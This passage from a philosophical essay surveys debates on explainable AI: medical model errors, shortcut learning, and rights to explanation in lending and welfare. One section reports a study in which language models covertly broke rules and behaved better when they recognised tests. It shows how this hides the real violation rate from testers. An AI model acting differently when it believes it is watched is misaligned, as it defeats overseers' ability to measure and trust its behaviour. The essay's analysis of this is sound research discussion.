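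Later work suggests that they gave up measured accuracy to avoid a real danger, though a reliabilist might object that nobody had demonstrated it at the time. Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model on one of the same datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and had 46 features. A graph for each feature shows how much each value adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk score, and ten charts do the same for pairs of features that matter in combination. The contributions add up to the log odds of death, which convert into a probability. If a patient would otherwise have a 10% risk and the asthma graph subtracts 0.5, the predicted risk drops to about 6%. An expert who distrusts the graph can set its contribution to zero, which returns the prediction to 10%.

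The asthma pattern turned up again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients get earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the readable rules did not cover them. If so, fixing the network for asthma alone would have left other patients at risk.

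Even with an interpretable model, people need other knowledge to recognise such mistakes. A graph in which asthma lowers risk looks just like a graph of something that really protects patients. Doctors could recognise the error because they knew that asthma is dangerous and knew how hospitals treat it. Where medical knowledge is thin, an odd graph might reflect either an error or a discovery. Doctors' sense of what is plausible can also be wrong, as the history of radical mastectomy shows. Reading the model helps most when people also know, or can find out, how the data were produced. For example, the graph for heart rate had such an odd shape that the researchers looked into it and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever compiled the records had treated all rates in that range as normal and entered them as zero.

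It is hard to say how common such problems are. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. This is an expert's impression, not a count, but there is reason to expect something like it in general, because medical records show what happened to patients under the treatment they received. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, no model can learn from its records what would happen to those patients without aspirin.

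### Foreseeing failure in new conditions

The asthma rule was dangerous because using it would have changed how hospitals treated patients. Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A hospital may use different cameras from those that produced the training images, label its data differently, or serve a different population. Grote says such shifts threaten any statistical model, but deep networks especially, because they use so many input variables.

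Deep networks also tend to pick up shortcuts. Grote cites a 2021 study of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders rather than on signs of disease. Someone who knows that a network relies on shoulder position can predict that it will fail at a hospital that positions patients differently. The network's accuracy on the original images gives no reason to expect this failure.

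Grote uses the point against London's comparison with drugs. If a drug works in a trial whose participants represent all the relevant groups, doctors often expect it to work elsewhere, although philosophers of science dispute how far they should. A successful trial of a model gives less reason to expect this, because the model might do much worse at another hospital in the same city. In Thailand, for example, poor lighting at one hospital spoiled many of the eye images for a model that had outperformed specialists during training. But this example shows the limits of trials more clearly than the harm of opacity. An engineer who understood the model perfectly would not have known about the lighting, and a short pilot at the hospital would have revealed the problem.

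Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new conditions. Developers could instead train the model on data so varied that new hospitals rarely present anything unfamiliar, or remove misleading cues from the images. He doubts that either approach would be enough on its own in medicine, where privacy rules help keep datasets small and there are too many possible cues to remove.

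### Correcting and contesting decisions

Buijsman argues that people who put accuracy first are measuring the wrong thing. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision with the model's advice, so the model's accuracy helps only if it improves that decision. This requires appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

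The difference can be large. Suppose again that the doctor is right in 90% of cases and the model in 95%. If the model is opaque and she follows it in 30% of their disagreements, without being able to tell when it is right, her final accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 90%, or 91.5%. A better opaque model that is right 97% of the time would raise her accuracy only to 92.1%. Now suppose she has an interpretable model that is right just 93% of the time, but she can check its reasoning well enough to follow it in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and only 30% of those where it is wrong. If their errors are independent, she will be right more than 95% of the time, even though this model is the least accurate of the three.

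These figures rest on the assumption that being able to follow a model helps people tell when it is wrong, which a critic would dispute. Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored good advice or stopped paying attention to it. Explanations have had poor results so far, but he replies that they did not make people understand the models, so we can learn little from those experiments about what understanding would do. That may be so, but it leaves him with limited evidence for his claim. He also argues that people would probably not go to the trouble of explaining important decisions to each other if doing so did not improve the decisions. But they might do it for other reasons, such as avoiding blame.

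People can also correct a mistake after the decision. If the loan applicant's file contains a stranger's default, she only needs to see her data. But she might accept every entry and still think the bank drew the wrong conclusion, for example because it counted a gap in her earnings against her when she was on parental leave. Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation in that case, since the applicant cannot answer the bank's reasoning without knowing it. He considers a proposal that would let people like her suggest a different dividing line between approvals and refusals, which the bank could test against its own. But with an opaque model, nobody is sure where the existing line is, and the bank would need a reason to adopt her line beyond the fact that it would get her the loan.

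A good objection also helps the bank avoid repeating the mistake. Developers can sometimes diagnose a fault from the outputs alone. For example, it is easy to guess why Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Subtler faults are harder to trace, but Buijsman concedes that tracing them may not help much, because developers can do little to a neural network except retrain it on other data. In the pneumonia project, by contrast, the researchers could fix the fault as soon as they saw it. This part of the argument therefore supports using interpretable models more than it supports explaining opaque ones.

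### Systems that behave differently under test

Evidence of reliability is useful only if a model behaves in testing as it will in use, which is doubtful for some recent AI systems. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training meant to stop language models from covertly breaking rules. After the training, the models covertly broke rules much less often in tests. But their written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that recognising a test made the models behave better, so they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

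Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, testers will measure a violation rate of 2%, but the rate in real use will be 10%. Running ten times as many tests would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

The bank's network is unlikely to have this problem, because it does the same arithmetic on an application whether the bank is testing the network or lending money. The problem arises for general-purpose systems, whose inputs contain clues about who is using them and why. It is also harder to deal with than the shortcuts in the X-ray networks. Testers can expose a reliance on shoulder position by collecting images from more hospitals, but more tests do not help if the model recognises them as tests too.

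In this study, the researchers learned from reading the models' reasoning that they could not take the test results at face value, which gives some support to the view that explanations are needed. But written reasoning can omit things that affected a model's behaviour, so a model that never mentions a test may still be responding to signs of one. Methods for reading a model's internals might detect this, if they are accurate enough.

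### Different goals, different explanations

The pneumonia researchers, the loan applicant and the testers each need to understand something different about a model. The philosopher Oliver Buchholz builds on this point in his means-end account of explainable AI, the field that develops post-hoc explanations. He starts from the principle of instrumental rationality that, when an aim concerns what somebody believes or understands, people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that aim. A developer should therefore decide what to explain, to whom and for what purpose before choosing a method.

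For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. Buchholz thinks this explanation suits someone who wants to contest the refusal, because it connects her data to the decision and requires no mathematics. But he thinks it doesn't suit someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time, because it ignores cause and effect outside the model. If she took a better-paid job, the bank might then refuse her for having only just started it. Buchholz also doubts that fitting a simple linear model around one prediction helps users much if they cannot understand the result.

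On this view, whether a model is explainable depends on who needs the explanation and why. The pneumonia researchers needed to see the whole model, because explanations of single predictions would have revealed the asthma rule only if someone had asked about an asthmatic patient. The loan applicant wants to know about one decision and has little use for dozens of graphs. An explanation that works well for her is no evidence that the bank can predict how its model will behave in a recession.

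Buchholz's account is mainly a guide to choosing among explanations. But once a developer has stated her goal, she can also ask whether she needs an explanation to reach it.

### Whether something else would do

Krishnan thinks interpretability is often unnecessary for good results, because people who complain about opacity usually want something further, such as justified beliefs or freedom from discrimination. When they call the problem a lack of interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem. If audits, outcome statistics or monitoring would serve the same goal, interpretability is not needed as a means to it. Buijsman agrees that if an opaque system still leads to better results, despite the difficulties of relying on it and correcting it, then results give no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain.

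Accuracy tests on more records of the same kind would not detect a model that is right for the wrong reasons, since the asthma rule would pass them. An auditor could find the rule by giving a black box the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and seeing that asthma lowers the predicted risk. With 46 features, she could test every one, and even all 1,035 pairs. Grote describes researchers who did something similar with a model that predicts kidney injury, setting the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the predictions changed. He considers this a useful check but no guarantee, given how many variables the model uses. The auditor's method is also more a way of understanding the model than a substitute for understanding it, since she learns something about the model when she discovers the asthma rule.

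A randomised trial can substitute for an explanation. A large enough trial would show that asthmatic patients were dying, even if nobody knew why, but patients would die in the process. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that trials and explanations can be used together. Trials are slow and expensive, and developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before trying them on patients. They might sometimes discard a good model that only looks implausible, but in the pneumonia case this seems a much smaller risk than testing the asthma rule on asthmatic patients.

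Local pilots and monitoring can often remove the need to foresee new conditions. They work best when failures show up quickly and do little damage, as when a lender tries a model on a few small loans. They work badly when errors stay hidden, as when surgeons removed tumours unnecessarily after the factory closed, or when even the first few failures would be very serious.

Other methods can also do much of what explanations do in correcting decisions. A hospital can measure how often its doctors are right with and without a model, and keep whichever works better. A bank can assign each appeal to an officer who decides it without seeing the network's estimate. The applicant on parental leave might then get her loan without anyone learning why the network refused her. However, appeals take staff time, and hers would not fix the network, so the same fault would affect the next applicant who had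 taken leave and did not appeal.

Substitutes for interpretability are weakest when a system can recognise tests. Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, but they then need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. Monitoring a system in real use partly avoids the problem, but it starts only after people have begun to depend on the system, and covert rule-breaking is hard to spot from outside. Understanding the system's internal workings would be especially valuable here. But nobody has built a general-purpose language model that people can follow step by step, so this understanding would have to come from post-hoc methods, and testers would also need evidence that those methods accurately describe how the model works.

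## The view that people are owed explanations of decisions about them

Some philosophers think that a bank owes an explanation to a woman whose loan it refused, even if audits and appeals would give its customers results just as good as an interpretable model would. On their view, she has a claim to know why the bank refused her, however accurate its model is, because the decision is about her and she has to live with it.

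Vredenburgh gives a detailed defence of this view in *The Right to Explanation*, which opens with Josef K., the central character of Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Police officers arrest K. but cannot tell him the charge. He never learns what he is supposed to have done or how the court works, and a year later the authorities execute him. Vredenburgh thinks the story is horrifying partly because the outcome seems both arbitrary, since K. could not have obeyed rules he did not know, and inevitable, since he cannot answer a charge he has never heard. She means her argument to cover opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque algorithms.

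### What it takes to establish a right

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what people and institutions may do at their own discretion. These limits burden decision-makers and sometimes other people, so she accepts one only if it meets three conditions. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat. It must be necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives do. And the burden it imposes must be tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

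The cost condition requires an arrangement to be justifiable to each person. It differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because a small saving for each of many people does not automatically outweigh a serious complaint from one. In a 2020 interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vredenburgh accepted that explanation has drawbacks. Some models might find complex patterns that lead to fairer decisions, but people might have to give them up because they are too hard to explain. She also warned that a cost-benefit analysis that ignored the moral importance of explanations might just support current practice, in which employers do not have to explain why they fire people.

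### Informed self-advocacy

She wants to protect people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the abilities they use to look after their interests and values within an institution. Representation is the ability to tell decision-makers what one needs and cares about, for example by commenting on a proposed rule. Agency is the ability to plan around existing rules, as people do when they spend years gaining the qualifications for a job. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Agency partly depends on accountability, since it makes little sense to spend three years qualifying for a job if a clerical error could get the application rejected and nobody would correct it.

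Vredenburgh limits her claim to institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary, so a chess club does not have to support these abilities in the people it turns away. In a hierarchy, some people set rules for others and back them with sanctions, and knowledge of the rules and the facts is scattered across many offices. The people in charge may abuse their power, or make bad rules in good faith because they know too little about those who have to follow them. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power, as with a criminal court, or if it distributes something so important that they cannot reasonably do without it. The right can therefore apply to private firms, since a person who needs a job cannot turn down every employer.

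Vredenburgh argues that self-advocacy is a condition of legitimacy and fairness in such institutions. A state can legitimately punish someone only if that person had a chance to obey the law. A competition for jobs is fair only if the candidates have roughly equal chances to find out what they must do to qualify. Opaque rules undermine both legitimacy and fairness. She mentions online platforms that automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level. If the workers don't know how the platform calculates their ratings, they can't protect their position or show that they lost it by mistake.

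### Kyle Behm and the difference between evidence and explanation

In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for. Every employer gave him a personality test and then rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, claiming that the companies were using the tests to discriminate.

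The case seems to count against a right to explanation. Nobody explained the rejections to Behm, yet one piece of evidence from a friend was enough for a complaint. Evidence is usually easier to supply than an explanation, and audits can produce it. In reply, Vredenburgh thinks most applicants in Behm's position whose fathers were not lawyers would not have complained. A low test score does not look objectionable to someone who doesn't know why the employer cares about it or whether that reason is any good.

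A sceptic might conclude that other applicants like Kyle need a lawyer more than an explanation. Vredenburgh partly agrees, since she thinks institutions should give people access to free experts and advocates. The lawyer would still have to learn why the employer used the test before he could say what was wrong with it, but the employer could give its reasons to him or to the Commission. So the case better supports making employers justify their tests to somebody competent than making them send every rejected applicant an explanation. Vredenburgh herself says the case does not show that most labour-market decisions require explanations.

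### Rules and their justification

Vredenburgh thinks people are owed explanations that describe an institution's rules at a high level. For representation and accountability, these explanations should also include the main reasons for the rules, or the reasons why the institution applied them correctly. Her example is the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications and in late 2017 sought public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. If the commission had only asked people whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many would not have understood the question, and others would not have known what to consider. People can agree or disagree with a notice that sets out the proposed rule and the reasons for it.

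To exercise agency, people need causal explanations that combine the decision rules with general facts, such as what leads borrowers to repay. If earning more and owing less would both help the loan applicant repay, but the bank gives much more weight to debt, she should pay off her card before looking for a better-paid job. Such advice also discourages gaming, because a borrower who follows it becomes more likely to repay, rather than just getting a higher score.

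A bank could instead list the changes that would have reversed this particular refusal. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the bank must choose which changes to mention, and so must judge what would be best for the applicant, which they call "paternalism in the name of autonomy". It could respect her preferences only by finding out more about her life. They also note that these explanations assume the model won't change. If the bank retrains its network next month, the applicant may make every change on the list and still be refused.

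Vredenburgh also prefers general rules because she thinks personalised explanations would burden decision-makers too much. But general rules do not reveal some mistakes, such as a stranger's default recorded in the applicant's file.

### The Australian welfare debts

Vredenburgh's best example of a rule that exposes a mistake comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to detect people who had received more in benefits than they were entitled to. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the algorithm estimated this by dividing the person's income for the year by the number of fortnights. (Vredenburgh puts that number at 24, but a year has 26.)

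A fruit picker might earn 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, for a total of 26,000 dollars, and earn nothing and claim benefits in the other 13. The algorithm divides 26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, including those in which she truthfully reported no income.

Her apparent debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. She had no income and was entitled to the full 600 dollars, but an income of 1,000 dollars would have reduced her entitlement to 200. The algorithm therefore calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, and the government bills her 5,200 dollars when she owes nothing.

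If the notice says only that her income was too high, she can check only her income for the year, which is correct. Once she knows about the averaging, she can see what went wrong and send in her payslips. Vredenburgh reports that campaigns to publicise the method have let people correct mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case. They could do this because the fault was in the general rule.

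The case is strong evidence that people need to know the rules officials apply to them, but much weaker evidence about complex models. The algorithm did a division that anyone could follow once told about it, so the remedy was to make it public. Nobody can publish a neural network's rule in a form that the fruit picker could check in the same way.

For complex models, Vredenburgh suggests training a simpler model with explicit rules to imitate the black box, testing whether the two agree on new cases, and using the simpler model's rules to explain decisions. The institution could then keep the accuracy of the complex model. But if the two models agree on 95% of 10,000 applications, 500 people will be given a rule that predicts a different decision from the one they received, and unusual applicants may be especially likely to be among them. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a misleading simple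 model could create an illusion of understanding and give decision-makers more scope to be unfair.

### Cost, help and stakes

Even an accurate explanation may be of little use, because a simple one may leave out what a person needs and a detailed one may be usable only by experts. Vredenburgh proposes keeping explanations general and providing people to help with them. She cites a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. People received denial notices that said "failure to cooperate". A state senator, Vi Simpson, complained that claimants used to call their caseworker to find out which paper or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. An adviser who sees many such notices can also spot a pattern that no single claimant could.

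For models that even an adviser can describe only vaguely, Vredenburgh makes the duty to explain depend on the stakes. If the stakes are low, the right to an explanation does not apply. If they are high and the institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, it may not use an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. For important benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations can be enough, as long as all candidates are equally well placed to use them.

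The duty also varies between societies. Where poorer people need credit to pay for their education, mistakes in loan applications matter more, and banks should give more personal explanations. If the government required banks to use several different scoring models, explaining any one of them would matter less, since an applicant refused under one might succeed under another.

In the most serious cases, then, the right amounts to a ban on black boxes. That is a lot to require of a welfare office whose black box makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives. People who lose their benefits because the office switched to a less accurate model would also have a complaint. Vredenburgh says the drawbacks of banning complex procedures everywhere would be too great, but she offers no precise way to weigh extra mistakes against lost opportunities to understand the rules.

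### Legitimate power and personal autonomy

The political philosopher Seth Lazar bases his case for explanations on the power that decision-makers hold. As Taylor (2023) summarises it in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Lazar argues that automated decision-making intensifies existing relations of power, so it must meet a publicity requirement. The people who authorise the power must be able to determine that others are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar thinks this requires explanations.

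On this argument, a welfare office may owe explanations to many more people than its claimants. If the citizens of a democracy authorise the office's power, even those who will never claim a benefit can ask how it makes decisions. They can ask this even if every decision is correct. An algorithm might correctly identify every debt by using medical records that parliament had barred the office from consulting. Citizens could not discover this from a list of the debts, but they could from a list of the data the algorithm receives, without understanding how it combines them. Lazar's requirement may therefore sometimes call for less than an interpretable model. It is also harder to apply to the bank, because it is not obvious who authorises a bank's power over borrowers.

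The philosopher Bram Vaassen argues that when institutions use opaque algorithms for life-changing decisions, they can undermine personal autonomy by preventing people from shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. The people affected lack causal knowledge about the decisions. For example, a nurse might apply to ten hospitals that all use the same screening model, and all of them might reject her. The cause might be a gap in her employment or a missing certificate. If she spends a year getting the certificate and the gap was the cause, she has wasted the year, even if the model ranked her exactly as the hospitals wanted.

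Learning that nothing will change the decision can also help. Taylor gives the example of a person whom a health insurer turns down because of an existing medical condition. She can't remove the condition, but she can look for a different insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system. In *What we informationally owe each other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham base claims to information on people's cognitive agency as well as their practical agency, so information can matter for how people understand their situation as well as for what they do about it. They hold that other considerations can outweigh these claims.

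Taken alone, an argument from autonomy may imply that people are owed too many explanations. An actor could plan her career better if every director explained why she had failed an audition, but few people think that directors owe her this. Vredenburgh's restriction to institutions that people cannot avoid helps explain why a welfare office is different.

### Whether the explanations are available

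Taylor accepts that explanations would help people to judge whether decisions are fair, protect their autonomy and notice wider social harm. She doubts whether automated systems can provide such explanations. She assumes that we can at least partly explain a decision by naming a difference-maker, something without which the decision would have gone the other way. But naming the wrong one may be of little help. Suppose a bank turns down a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. A long history might matter because it indicates that a person uses credit responsibly, or only because it is correlated with being rich. The second reason is arguably less fair, so the applicant can't evaluate the decision without knowing why her loan history made a difference.

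Taylor sees three problems with a right to such explanations. First, with complex models, it may be impossible to identify the difference-makers reliably, and an explanation that exists only in principle is no use to the people who need it. Second, people who ask why a factor mattered are often asking for reasons, and it is doubtful that a machine has any. Third, companies would have to accept far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. Taylor does not think this last point refutes the right, but it means the case for it has to be very strong.

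She recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, however it works. She mentions the automated calculation that replaced final exams for many UK students in 2020. It took into account the performance expected of each school, so students at underperforming schools received lower grades, and there was a public outcry.

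Defenders can answer part of this. Vredenburgh wants the reasons in favour of a rule, and the people who adopted the rule can give those however the machine works. Some recent work goes further and drops the demand for transparency. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, and that this helps them contest decisions and plan more than transparency does. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) likewise concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

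This would avoid Taylor's problem with motives, but it could let institutions defend themselves too easily. Suppose the bank's network refused the applicant because of her postcode. An official looking for a justification finds two late payments in her file and writes that these made the refusal correct. Even if they did, neither she nor her neighbours with perfect records would know that the network counts their postcode against them.

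Judging by outcomes has a different weakness. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and 300 of the refusals are mistakes. An auditor who checks a random sample of 500 refusals will find about 15 mistakes and correctly estimate an error rate of about 3%. That may be enough to show that the bank needs a better model, but it doesn't help the other 285 people, who can't tell from the error rate that their own refusals were mistakes. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

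### Whether a right is the best protection

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to have decisions about them explained. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that a state must justify its power in terms all citizens could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. In their view, such rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from them. They add that defenders of these rights demand more justification for automated decisions than they do in similar areas of policy.

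Each complaint fits some plausible cases. If an officer re-examines every refusal from scratch, an explanation may add nothing. If the model is a large neural network, perhaps nobody can explain it. A welfare office with a fixed budget might prevent more injustice by hiring auditors than by writing explanations.

Vredenburgh anticipates the first complaint by describing the right to explanation as one of several rights that support each other. Claimants need an explanation to know whether to appeal, and an appeals process to get a decision overturned. If an office reviewed every decision from scratch, claimants would not have to know whether to appeal, but the office would give up most of the savings from automation.

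Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But the rarity of a mistake does not settle whether people should have protection against it, because nobody knows in advance who will need it. If each explanation costs two dollars and one in a thousand reveals a mistake that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, each discovery costs 2,000 dollars. That would be worth spending to discover a false welfare debt of 5,200 dollars, but not a wrongly refused store card.

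Someone who shares Vredenburgh's view of tolerable cost would say instead that the person with the false debt has a much stronger complaint than anyone who has to pay a share of the two dollars. Either way, the reply depends on explanations being cheap and on people using them to find mistakes. Both conditions are plausible for the Australian algorithm but uncertain for a neural network.

### Accuracy in open-ended decisions

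In 2026, Cordasco and Véliz raised a more specific objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. An explanation helps someone advocate for herself only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently). They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance. Requiring full explanations would then systematically make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation. Véliz reaches this conclusion even though she has also criticised Durán and Jongsma for being too relaxed about black boxes.

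A university hiring a researcher, for example, could commit to criteria that any candidate can verify, such as the number of papers published. But the committee may not know what will make someone good at the job until it has read the candidates' work and compared their ideas. If it has to defend its choice by criteria that outsiders can check, it may choose someone with many mediocre papers. Cordasco and Véliz see this trade-off in human decisions and argue that a similar one arises with AI systems.

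Welfare is different, because the law sets who is entitled to what. The fruit picker's entitlement depended on her fortnightly income, and a full explanation of the calculation would have made the decisions more accurate. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Vredenburgh's strongest examples. Lending is harder to classify, because the bank knows it wants repayment but has to discover what predicts it.

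Vredenburgh can also say that she never asked for full explanations of open-ended decisions. She allows employers to give fairly abstract accounts of how they choose, and takes no position on exactly which decisions in the labour market require an explanation. This brings the two sides closer, but people then get less from the right in some of the decisions that affect them most. How much accuracy a bank or hospital loses by using a model that people can follow is an empirical question.

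Cordasco and Véliz still think that organisations sometimes owe people full explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a right to an explanation on trust between companies and the people whose data they use. They deny that informed consent is complete once someone has agreed to hand over her data. On their view, a company that later puts the data to a new use may still owe her an account of what it is doing.

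### A right to a means

Vredenburgh calls explanations "necessary means" to informed self-advocacy. People can have a right to something that is valuable only as a means. A defendant has a right to a lawyer, for example, though a lawyer who could not help him would be worthless. So even if Vredenburgh's argument succeeds, it does not show that understanding a decision is valuable in itself.

Vredenburgh's account of necessity supports the same conclusion. An explanation is necessary in her sense if it protects self-advocacy better than the alternatives, so a better alternative would remove the basis for the right. She also thinks it is sometimes best to reduce people's need for self-advocacy. When only a few routes lead to a good career, advice on how to satisfy the gatekeepers is very important, and a society might do better to open more routes than to give more advice. People would then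 need fewer explanations, and she does not suggest that this would be a loss.

Her view still differs from the view that only good decisions matter. The models at Bank A and Bank B agree on every application, but people can follow only Bank A's. Suppose auditors catch the same errors at Bank B, and its customers make the same successful second applications, so that both banks' customers end up with the same loans. Bank B's customers relied on other people and luck, whereas Bank A's can spot errors and work out how to reapply themselves. If an institution is fairer partly because it lets people do this, as Vredenburgh's argument suggests, then Bank A is fairer even though the loans are the same.

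To find out whether understanding adds anything further, we would have to give Bank B's customers the same ability to argue, plan and contest without letting them understand how the bank decides, and it is hard to imagine how we could. Knowing the rules seems to be part of informed self-advocacy, not just a cause of it. A defender could therefore claim that understanding has constitutive value, much like philosophers who regard explanation as part of respect. Vredenburgh does not make that claim, and her case for the right does not depend on it.

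## The view that understanding is valuable in itself

Other philosophers claim that understanding has value beyond its effects, as Vredenburgh does in a separate paper. Some argue on moral grounds that something is wrong with a society in which people live under decisions nobody can understand, even if every decision is right. Others argue from epistemology, the theory of knowledge, that understanding something is better than merely having true beliefs about it, whether it is a lending model or a volcano. The moral arguments apply only where one person's decisions affect another, while the epistemic arguments would apply equally to a hobbyist who took apart a retired credit model out of curiosity.

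### Colaner's three arguments

Colaner (2022) makes the most direct moral case for this view in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* He accepts that explanations can lead to fairness, trust and accountability, but thinks they would matter without these benefits, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He offers three arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualisation, and considers each sufficient by itself. According to Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, Colaner thinks opaque systems threaten people's participation in decisions, their knowledge of how AI influences them, and their chance to actualise themselves by making decisions.

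The argument from participation can be reconstructed with three premises. Treating someone as a human being, rather than as an object to sort, partly means letting her take part in decisions that shape her life. She can take part in a decision only if she can follow the reasoning behind it. Nobody can follow the reasoning behind an opaque model's output. A bank that relies on such a model therefore shuts the applicant out of the decision, even if it gives her the loan.

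The second premise is too strong. A defendant in a jury trial can testify, call witnesses and challenge the evidence, and the jury usually gives no reasons for its verdict. Few people would say that the defendant takes no part. But she knows the charge and what the prosecution has to prove, so she can direct her evidence at that. The loan applicant doesn't know what counts against her. Participation seems to require knowing what matters to a decision, though perhaps not how the decision-maker weighed it.

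The isolation test shows that this argument gives understanding constitutive value, meaning value as part of something good in itself. Suppose Bank A pins its points sheet to the wall but refuses to hear any comment on it. Its customers understand the model but have no part in the decision, so on this argument they remain shut out. The argument therefore treats taking part as good in itself, and understanding is one element of taking part, as hearing the evidence is one element of defending oneself.

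The argument from knowledge is simpler. Acting on people in ways they cannot know about dehumanises them, and opaque systems do this. Of the three arguments, this is the best candidate for showing that understanding is valuable as an end, because the understanding does not have to be part of some larger activity. If customers of Bank A and Bank B get the same loans and feel equally content, it is still true that only Bank A's customers know what is happening to them.

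But people live with many influences they don't understand, such as their hormones or the world price of wheat, and rarely feel dehumanised by them. The network seems different because other people choose to use it and are responsible for what it does. If so, understanding is worth having for its own sake only where it concerns how other people treat us. This value depends on a relation, so it could be final but not strictly intrinsic. It is close to the constitutive value of being on proper terms with the people who decide.

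Khalili reports an argument from actualisation, on which people can fully actualise themselves only by taking a meaningful part in decisions. For this to show that understanding is valuable, we have to add that actualising oneself is part of a good life, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, and that nobody can participate meaningfully in a procedure she cannot follow. Whether the value is instrumental or constitutive depends on how understanding contributes. If reading the points sheet trains people's judgement, the training is an effect, and we remove it in the isolation test by supposing that Bank B's customers develop equally good judgement in some other way. If exercising judgement is itself part of a good life, understanding again has constitutive value.

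Even on that reading, the applicant has little at stake, since she might read a points sheet once every few years. A loan officer who spends forty years approving whatever the network approves loses much more. The argument from actualization is therefore stronger for people who make decisions with AI than for the people they decide about, although Colaner's term "dehumanisation" more naturally suggests harm to the second group.

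### Dehumanisation as a harm

A critic can object that dehumanisation is a harm. If opaque systems dehumanise people and explanations prevent this, explanations are valuable as a means of prevention, like vaccines. Colaner would then have identified another instrumental benefit.

The objection succeeds if dehumanisation is a psychological injury. People who cannot make sense of something terrible that has happened to them often find it harder to come to terms with it, and an explanation may help. That is a good reason to explain, but it values the explanation for its effect, which counselling might in principle also provide.

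Colaner can reply that dehumanisation is a way of treating someone, and that it may wrong a person who never suffers from it. A man whose neighbour secretly reads his diary has a complaint even if he never finds out. In the same way, a contented customer of Bank B might have a complaint if the bank handles her application by means nobody could explain to her. If the wrong consists in leaving her without an explanation, then giving her one is part of treating her properly rather than a means of preventing the wrong.

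The reply works only if opacity is dehumanising, and that needs more argument than the diary case, where the neighbour plainly breaks a rule. A housing office that allocates flats by lottery cannot tell a losing family why it lost, except that its number did not come up. Most people would not call this dehumanising. Colaner could answer that the family understands the lottery, because the rule is simple and the office has told everyone what it is. The distinction is plausible, but it suggests that people need to know the procedure and may not need a reason for each result.

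Khalili objects to Colaner on different grounds, arguing that whether an explanation is good always depends on its use. In his view, an explanation that helps terrorists carry out an attack is not good merely because it gives them more knowledge or a larger part in decisions. Colaner could answer that the terrorists' understanding has some value, which the deaths vastly outweigh. Or he could borrow Korsgaard's idea that people value some things for their own sakes only under certain conditions, and say that those conditions are not met here. Khalili adds that technological artefacts can only be instrumentally valuable. This seems right about explanation software, but it leaves open whether the understanding people get from the software is valuable as more than a means.

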